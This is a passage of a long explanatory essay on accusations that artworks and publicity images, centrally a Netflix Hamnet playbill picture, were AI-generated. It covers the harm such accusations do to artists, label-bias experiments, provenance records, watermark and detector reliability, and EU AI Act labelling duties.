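Automated systems also flag musicians' work as possibly AI-generated. In April 2026, according to 音乐先声, the metalcore band Zao was preparing a new record when TuneCore, its distributor for more than ten years, questioned whether the band had used generative AI. Zao published its recording files, but at first could not reach anyone at the company who could explain the problem. A distributor's suspicion can do more harm than an insulting comment because the distributor can keep a record off streaming services.

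Artists who sell directly to customers may have to prove in front of an audience that they didn't use AI. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), an interview study of online communities for commissioned art, examines a practice called AI duidu, in which a suspected artist draws live. Artists had previously answered suspicions with layer files, process videos or annotated explanations. Some interviewees still worried about cheating off camera, and one suggested watching the artist in person. Artists may need hours to answer an accusation that took moments to make.

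Surveys show that this worry is part of a wider strain on the profession. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) surveyed 378 professionals, who reported that generative AI had brought more stress and fewer job opportunities. It cites an earlier analysis of social media posts in which artists described growing distrust because people suspected their work was AI-made. The posts show that suspicion troubles artists, but not how many have lost work because of it.

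The burden of these accusations probably falls unevenly. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) draws on earlier writing to argue that Black and other nonwhite authors have been accused disproportionately. It also says newcomers are at higher risk because they haven't yet developed a recognisable style. Much of this concerns books, so it may not fully apply to pictures. The point about newcomers very likely does, because students, unlike established illustrators, can't point to work they made before image generators existed.

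Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* (2026) reports the most expensive known example, also from publishing, in which a $2 million book deal collapsed amid rumours that the author, Jerry Falade, had used AI. Falade denied it. The trade publication Deadline reported that the underlying concern was money, since any question about AI might leave the book and its adaptations without copyright protection. A buyer with that concern has reason to withdraw while the doubt is unresolved, even if the rumour is false.

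### What the label does to the work

Accusing someone of making a picture with AI labels the picture as AI-made, and experiments suggest that this label alone can make people like it less. To show this, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its maker. *Know Your Author* (2026) finds that much of the research instead compares AI pictures with human ones, so one set may simply be better. *Where does the bias begin?* avoids this problem by using only AI-made paintings, presenting some as human work, and swapping the labels between groups of participants so that each painting appeared equally often under both.

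*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several experiments on AI labels. In one, 565 people rated paintings labelled either "AI-generated" or "human-created". The same paintings scored lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated". In another project, with 13 experiments and more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected AI. Confirming that AI was used can therefore further damage a work that viewers already distrust.

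People rate work lower when they believe AI made it, though they often can't tell the difference. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites research in which an AI label lowered ratings of art and poetry even though participants identified the real maker at close to chance. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which ratings fell even when people learned of the AI authorship after forming an impression. Someone who liked the *Hamnet* picture on Netflix could therefore have liked it less after reading Anderson's post.

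One likely reason is perceived effort. *Know Your Author* suggests that readers may assume an AI-labelled text took very little work and enjoy it less as a result. The review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* describes a related effect with human art, where learning about the skill behind a work makes non-experts more interested in it. A false accusation takes that away by denying that someone carefully drew the picture.

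These experiments probably overstate the effect of a single accusation on X. Participants get the label from the researcher and have little reason to doubt it, whereas an X post comes from a stranger and may attract people who disagree. But accusations can follow an artist from one picture to the next, which a single experiment doesn't reproduce. Chen and colleagues also warn that their data include no purchases, so they leave any effect on the market for human-made work to future research.

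### The case for public suspicion

Companies can ask a picture's designer, read the contract and open the working files, while viewers have only the finished picture. If viewers had to keep quiet until they had proof, companies could use AI secretly and nobody outside could object.

Complaints have exposed real uses of AI. Wizards changed its story because fans didn't accept the first one. Complaints also drew attention to Netflix's altered *Arcane* poster, which Allard School of Law's *Art vs. Algorithm* (2024) calls a careless slight to the artists. In both cases, waiting for a disclosure would probably have achieved nothing.

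Companies can also learn from complaints. After the *Magic* dispute, Wizards announced that it was reviewing how it worked with suppliers on marketing pictures. StingRe describes the same difficulty with the *Spider-Man* book, saying that freelancers used AI in work for a company that did not want it. A company that relies on outside artists may need viewers to spot AI use that its own checks missed.

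Consumers also have an interest in whether AI was used. People buy an art book to see how artists worked, and Foley asks what they are supposed to admire if software did much of the work. This argument is stronger for the *Spider-Man* book than for the *Hamnet* picture, because people don't subscribe to Netflix for its splash pages. They may still reasonably care whether the company pays designers to make them.

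An accusation of AI use can reveal something true even when the evidence for it is poor. Axios reports that viewers of Hank Green, a YouTube creator, suspected that an AI had written his script because he used the phrase "I appreciate the pushback". Green replied that he had ad-libbed the line, so the suspicion about the script may have been wrong. But he admitted that he used AI to find research papers, which he hadn't told his audience, and apologised.

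This is a strong case, and telling viewers to trust companies would be a mistaken response to it. But it only justifies demanding an explanation, and Anderson's post went further. Chromatic Studio confirmed its use of AI after somebody asked. Comic Book Club's *Marvel's 'Wonder Man' In-Universe Poster Art Is Reportedly "Touched Up By AI"* (2025) describes something similar. Fans thought an imitation of an old film poster looked wrong, and one of them asked staff at Marvel's stand at New York Comic Con about it. The reported answer was second-hand, but it was better evidence than another list of flaws.

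A company can easily ignore one viewer who politely asks whether it used AI, and an angry accusation attracts more attention. Accusers may therefore get results by sounding more certain than they are. But this also works against innocent people, and the person posting usually can't tell whether the accused is innocent.

### When everyone gets accused

The writer of Creative Bloq's *Fantastic Four* article worries that companies will start to wonder why they shouldn't use AI if people are going to accuse them of it anyway. A little arithmetic shows when that worry is right. If every accusation costs a company the same, the incentive to avoid AI is:

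(chance of an accusation with AI − chance of an accusation without AI) × cost of an accusation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that viewers say AI was used for 70% of the posters made with it and 20% of those made without it, and that each accusation costs the company $100,000. The company then expects to lose $50,000 more to accusations on a poster if it uses AI. If AI would save it only $40,000, it is better off hiring an illustrator.

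Now suppose viewers become more suspicious and accuse the makers of 85% of AI posters but also 55% of human-made ones. The gap between the two rates shrinks to 30 points, which reduces the incentive to avoid AI to $30,000. The company should therefore switch to AI, even though viewers are catching more AI posters than before.

The calculation changes if innocent companies can clear themselves. Suppose a false accusation costs only $20,000, because the company can publish its working files and most people accept them. With the more suspicious public, using AI then has an expected cost of $85,000, against $11,000 for human work. The incentive to avoid AI is $74,000, higher than it was at the start. The most important question is whether accusers will change their minds when they see good evidence, and Revoy's experience is discouraging.

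No company in these cases is known to have switched to AI for this reason. In February 2025, Marvel instead followed its disputed poster with retro artwork that Creative Bloq's writer thought nobody could mistake for AI. He had suggested that brands might choose such styles on purpose.

That would protect companies but harm artists somewhat, because it would let suspicious viewers decide what human art may look like. Polished digital painting would become risky, although people were making it long before image generators could copy it. Unfamiliar historical detail would become risky too, and a designer who followed the *Hamnet* dispute now has a reason to leave the long s out of an Elizabethan flyer.

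### Large companies and individual artists

A wrong accusation seems to have cost Netflix very little, if this one was wrong at all. The same mistake could cost a freelance illustrator a client. It is reasonable to want stronger evidence in the second case, and a simple rule gives a sense of how much stronger. Speaking up does more good than harm when the chance of being right is higher than:

harm of a wrong accusation ÷ (harm of a wrong accusation + harm of letting real AI use pass)

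If a wrong accusation would do as much harm as staying silent about real AI use, the accuser needs to be more than 50% sure. If it would do nine times as much harm, the accuser needs to be more than 90% sure. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but viewers can see that accusing a streaming service and accusing a student who sells portraits require different levels of certainty.

The rule covers only whether to raise a suspicion. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is AI-made could fairly question Netflix about it in public, but could not fairly call it "clearly AI-generated", because that claims more certainty than they have.

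Accusations against companies may also harm the artists who draw the pictures. Hargrave's article accused Marvel, but the *Spider-Man* picture has Scott McInnes's name on it. StingRe defended the company by placing responsibility for any shortcut "on the artist". Wizards blamed its supplier. In comics, readers follow particular artists, so there is hardly any difference between accusing the publisher and accusing the artist. The Beat examined accusations against Mike Deodato Jr. over *Ultimate Oz Universe* and concluded that, despite a lot of alleged evidence, there was no sure way to tell whether he had used AI. Deodato has to live with that doubt even after the publisher moves on to its next title.

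Nobody seems to have publicly named the person who made the *Hamnet* picture, which has probably limited the harm, but their colleagues and employer presumably know who it was. If they looked up how Elizabethan printers set an s and put it on the flyer by hand, their accusers took that detail as the main evidence that they hadn't done the work themselves.

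## How to find out how a picture was made

The *Hamnet* dispute went no further than the lettering, but there are several ways to find out more about the picture. Some take a few minutes and need only a search engine or a Netflix subscription, while others depend on a company answering a question. The quick checks should come first, because they can remove a suspicion altogether and help in deciding what to ask.

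### Looking up what seems wrong

A viewer should first read the flyer at the largest size available. Netflix's own page on a big screen is a better copy than the screenshot Anderson posted, because social networks usually compress uploaded pictures. The viewer should then search for the odd word together with the historical period. Searching for "firft" and "Shakespeare" should lead quickly to an explanation of the long s.

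Searching works less well for other oddities. A viewer can look up an old spelling or an unfamiliar costume, because somebody has written about them, but not a sixth finger. Finding nothing is also weak evidence of AI, since the viewer may not know the right words to search for.

### Comparing the flyer with the film

John calls the object in the picture "a prop flyer" but doesn't explain how he knows it came from the film. Anyone with access to *Hamnet* can check by pausing the film when Joan shows Agnes the playbill, a scene described by Scraps from the Loft. The paused frame may also show the disputed letter more clearly.

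Accidental details are better evidence than the wording or typeface when comparing the picture with the film. A designer could set the same words again, and an image generator could imitate the layout given a still from the film, but neither would be likely to reproduce every crease, ink blot and torn edge. If those details match, the picture almost certainly shows the sheet from the film. If only the printing matches, it may show a second copy, since film crews often make duplicates of paper props.

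A close match would settle where the flyer came from, but not whether somebody used AI to sharpen the photograph or extend its background. A mismatch would show less, because Netflix or the distributor could have had a new flyer printed for the publicity, perhaps with larger letters.

A researcher could also compare the Netflix picture with the film's publicity stills. Amblin, one of the companies behind the film, has nine on its website. The caption of one gives a file code and credits the photographer, Agata Grzybowska. If a still showed the flyer, a researcher could compare the Netflix picture with that original and ask the photographer about it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the Netflix picture with the film or its stills.

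### Searching for earlier copies

Reverse image search engines, such as Google Lens and TinEye, look online for copies of a picture you upload. An earlier copy could show who made the *Hamnet* picture. For example, if one appeared on a Focus Features page in 2025, the picture probably came from the distributor rather than Netflix.

Earlier copies can also show what somebody changed. If the search found a narrower version with a softer finish, laying it over the later one would show which parts of the background are new and how much somebody sharpened the picture. It wouldn't necessarily show which tool they used, because a designer can extend a plain background by copying pixels or by generating new ones.

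The date on a web page may not be the date of its picture, because a site may replace a picture without changing the article's date. Search engines also miss many pages. Finding no earlier copy is therefore poor evidence that the picture was new.

### Asking the people involved

The best sources are Netflix and Focus Features for the finished picture, and the film's art department for the flyer. 99% Invisible's *Hero Props* explains that specialist graphic designers make printed objects for films, and describes the work of one, Annie Atkins, whose props include telegrams, maps and passports.

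A presentation on the sets of *Hamnet* (2025), hosted by the Art Directors Guild, credits Lisa Williams as the graphic designer of the Globe theatre's backdrop and a shadow puppet theatre. It doesn't mention the playbill, so it would be wrong to assume that Williams made the playbill, let alone Netflix's picture of it. Williams would still be a sensible person to ask.

Six months before the dispute, the film's production designer, Fiona Crombie, discussed generative AI in an interview, *Production design of "Hamnet"* (Kirill, 2026). She could see the benefits of the technology but was "not convinced by it", and she worried that productions would expect a hundred quick ideas where a team now comes up with five or six. Her doubts make an AI-made prop somewhat less likely, but they are hardly evidence about the publicity picture, which somebody else may have made long after her team had left.

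Crombie also told Kirill that the film was not meant to be a documentary. The crew bought furniture from other periods and changed how the theatre staged its plays. A flyer that broke the old printers' rules would fit that approach, so a historical error on it would not be evidence that AI made it.

The wording of the question matters. "Is this picture AI?" invites a simple no from somebody who thinks only of pictures made from a prompt. A better question is whether anyone used generative AI to make, extend, enlarge or retouch any part of it. Even an honest answer may be wrong if an outside supplier did the work, so it helps to ask for files as well:

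- The original photograph would show what the camera recorded.
- The print file for the flyer would show who set the type, and in what font.
- The layered editing file would show how the designer combined the parts. Photoshop normally keeps the results of its generative fill on separate layers, along with the prompt.

A designer can merge those layers, so a file without them does not prove that nobody used AI. But a full set of files that fit together would be hard to fake, and would be much better evidence than anything a viewer could find in the finished picture. None of these files is public. Companies have little reason to release them over one complaint, and a freelancer may not have the right to.

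### Provenance records

Some files carry a provenance record, which describes how people and software made and edited the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Many products call the records Content Credentials.

A C2PA record works in four steps:

1. A camera or program writes a list of statements about the file, for example that a camera took the photograph or that a generative tool filled part of it.
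2. The program calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data it covers.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key. A certificate shows whose key it is, which is usually the company that makes the camera or software and not the person using it.
4. A checking program calculates the hash again, tests the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.

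When somebody edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, the program can add a new signed record that contains the old one. A complete chain of records might show a photograph of the flyer, then a crop, then a background that Photoshop generated. People could learn almost everything they wanted to know about the *Hamnet* picture from a chain like that.

The signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't guarantee that the record is true. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken. Even an accurate record that a camera took a picture doesn't rule out AI, because the camera may have photographed a print of an AI picture.

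Provenance records are also easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file that copies only the colours on the screen, so Anderson's can't contain the original record, even if Netflix's file had one. Websites also often remove these records when they resize pictures. The standard allows for a watermark or a fingerprint of the image that a checker can use to find a stored copy of the record, but only if somebody set it up beforehand.

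A researcher could save the picture from Netflix's page and put it through a public C2PA checker in a minute or two. If the checker found a valid record listing a generative tool, that would be strong evidence that somebody used one. Most pictures on the web have no such record, however they were made, so not finding one would show almost nothing.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the image itself, so it can survive a screenshot. The best known is SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It uses two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. One changes the colours across a picture too slightly for people to notice, and the other learns to recognise those changes. During training, engineers crop, compress, resize and recolour the marked pictures so that the networks learn a pattern that survives these edits.

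Google's detector reads the mark by looking for that pattern in the picture. Since November 2025, anyone has been able to use it through the Gemini app. This is the technical check best suited to Anderson's screenshot, but nobody seems to have published a result for it.

If the detector found a mark, that would be strong evidence that somebody had used an AI tool from Google or one of its partners on at least part of the picture. It would not show that AI had made the flyer, because Google also marks some real photographs that people have edited with its generative tools. A marked picture might show a real prop in front of an altered background.

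Finding no mark would show little, because the detector can't recognise pictures from companies that don't use SynthID, and heavy editing may have destroyed the pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25% of AI-made publicity pictures have a readable SynthID mark and that the detector wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of human-made pictures. If a viewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a picture was made with AI, finding a mark raises that to about 98%, while finding none lowers it only to about 16%.

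### Detection software

Detection software can assess a picture that has no record or watermark. Engineers train it on many human-made and AI-made pictures, and it learns statistical differences between them, such as patterns in the fine grain that a camera's sensor wouldn't leave. It then scores a new picture and labels it AI-made if the score passes a threshold.

The best automated tools have done well in tests. In their 2025 study of the "Real or Not" quiz, Microsoft's researchers reported that a detector they were developing was right more than 95% of the time on both real and AI-made images, far more often than the quiz's players. In Ha and colleagues' 2024 study of artworks, the commercial detector Hive was right about 98% of the time and mistook human work for AI less often than the expert artists did. Kim and colleagues found in 2026 that the best general-purpose AI models had become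 better than young adults at spotting AI-made portraits.

Detectors often do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues, tested them on real and fake material that people had come across online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, open-source image detectors scored 45% lower than on older tests. Those tests used older fakes, and their pictures had usually been compressed and edited less.

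The over-sharp finish of the *Hamnet* picture makes it hard to test reliably with AI detectors. Sharpening, noise reduction and enlargement all change the fine grain that detectors analyse, so they may wrongly flag a picture like this much more often than an ordinary photograph. There doesn't seem to be an established false-alarm rate for retouched film publicity pictures.

Heavy retouching could make a detector's result much weaker evidence of AI. If a detector flags 95% of AI pictures and 5% of human-made ones, a positive result raises a 20% chance of AI to 83%. If it flags 30% of heavily retouched human-made pictures, which is an invented figure, a positive result on such a picture raises the chance only to 44%. A viewer who had thought AI unlikely would then be unsure, which is a reason to ask Netflix about the picture but not to accuse it of anything.

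Counting how many detectors flag a picture is of limited use, because detectors trained on similar pictures may all mistake heavy sharpening for a sign of AI. It is more useful to run the same detector on other publicity pictures that have a similar finish and whose origins are known. If it also flags pictures made without AI, its result for the *Hamnet* picture is very weak evidence.

### What counts as "made with AI"

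Even with a perfect detector, we would need to define "made with AI". Photoshop has both generative and older tools, and a designer may use both within a few minutes. Allard School of Law describes the disputed *Arcane* picture as a poster that Netflix extended with AI, so most of what viewers saw was still the artists' work. It would be misleading to call the whole poster either "AI-generated" or free of AI.

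The word "AI" can mislead readers even when nothing in a film was generated. Axios reports that Deadline drew criticism for a headline implying that the director Gregg Araki had used AI in *I Want Your Sex*. The technology was a kind of audio processing based on machine learning, which is much older than today's chatbots. By that standard, much ordinary noise reduction would also count as AI.

It would be clearer to ask separately whether a person designed the flyer in the *Hamnet* picture, whether a camera photographed it, and whether software invented any of the background or only sharpened what was there. Somebody who objects to AI because it replaces illustrators will care most about who designed the flyer, while somebody worried about being deceived may care more about whether the photograph is real.

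In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) treats small technical changes as "standard editing", including sharpening, minor colour correction and filling in pixels to fit a different screen shape. Inserting an object in a way that changes a picture's meaning goes beyond standard editing, and so does combining images so that they misrepresent objects or events. Content that mixes human and AI work can still count as synthetic.

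This distinction is sensible but less exact than it looks. A designer who needs to fill a wide screen could use the same tool to add a strip of blank wall, which is probably standard editing, or to add a candle, a quill and much of a tavern, which may not be.

### The EU's labelling duties

Article 50 of the AI Act contains two duties that matter for pictures. Providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, must put a mark in the output that software can read and give people a way to check for it. Deployers, those who use such systems professionally, must visibly label deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

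Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks before Anderson's post. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a package of amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI until December 2027 but didn't change the substance of the transparency duties. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The fine for breaking either duty can be up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

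A missing watermark would also have shown little in August because the transition period was still running. Now that the period is over, a missing watermark should be somewhat more informative for new pictures. But the Commission only encourages websites to preserve the marks, so a picture may still lose its mark before it reaches the viewer.

A voluntary code gives companies more detail. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, it came out on 10 June, and the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate in July. Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* notes that a visible label under the code must include the letters "AI" but need not say whether AI generated the picture or only modified it. A label could therefore satisfy the code without telling a viewer whether AI made the flyer or the wall behind it.

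The table applies the Commission's guidelines to five ways of making a picture like Netflix's. The answers are for a picture made for use in the EU after both duties were fully in force. The guidelines are not binding and much depends on the individual case, so several answers are only probable.

| How somebody made the picture | Hidden mark from the provider? | Visible label from the company using AI? |
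|---|---|---|
| Photographed a prop and retouched it by hand | No | No |
| Sharpened the photograph with AI | No | No |
| Extended a plain background with AI | Probably not | Probably not |
| Put a photographed prop in an AI-made scene | Probably | Probably not |
| Generated the whole picture | Yes | Uncertain |

The last case is uncertain because the definition of a deep fake is broad. It covers objects that could plausibly have existed, such as a *Hamlet* playbill, and doesn't require intent to deceive. The Commission also counts an AI-made product image as a deep fake if it misleads people about the product. A viewer might mistake a generated flyer for a photograph of the prop from the film.

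However, under the guidelines, whether a picture counts as a deep fake depends partly on what its audience expects. AI-made historical buildings behind real actors don't count, and few people would take a costume drama's publicity image for a photograph of a document from 1600. Even if the picture did count, Netflix might need only a discreet notice, because a lighter rule covers deep fakes in evidently artistic or fictional works. The Commission's examples include film trailers on a streaming service. Purely commercial images don't qualify, and a splash page is partly artistic and partly commercial.

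The law probably didn't require a label on the *Hamnet* picture, however it was made. The film reached Netflix's American service on 6 July, so the picture probably existed before 2 August, and the Commission doesn't require anyone to label older deep fakes. The picture may also fall outside the law's territory. Bird & Bird explains that the rules apply when a company foresees use in the EU or puts the content on the globally accessible internet. Netflix lists the film's audio only in English and Latin American Spanish, which fits a release in the Americas, but it also has public web pages for its films, which could support an argument that the law applies.
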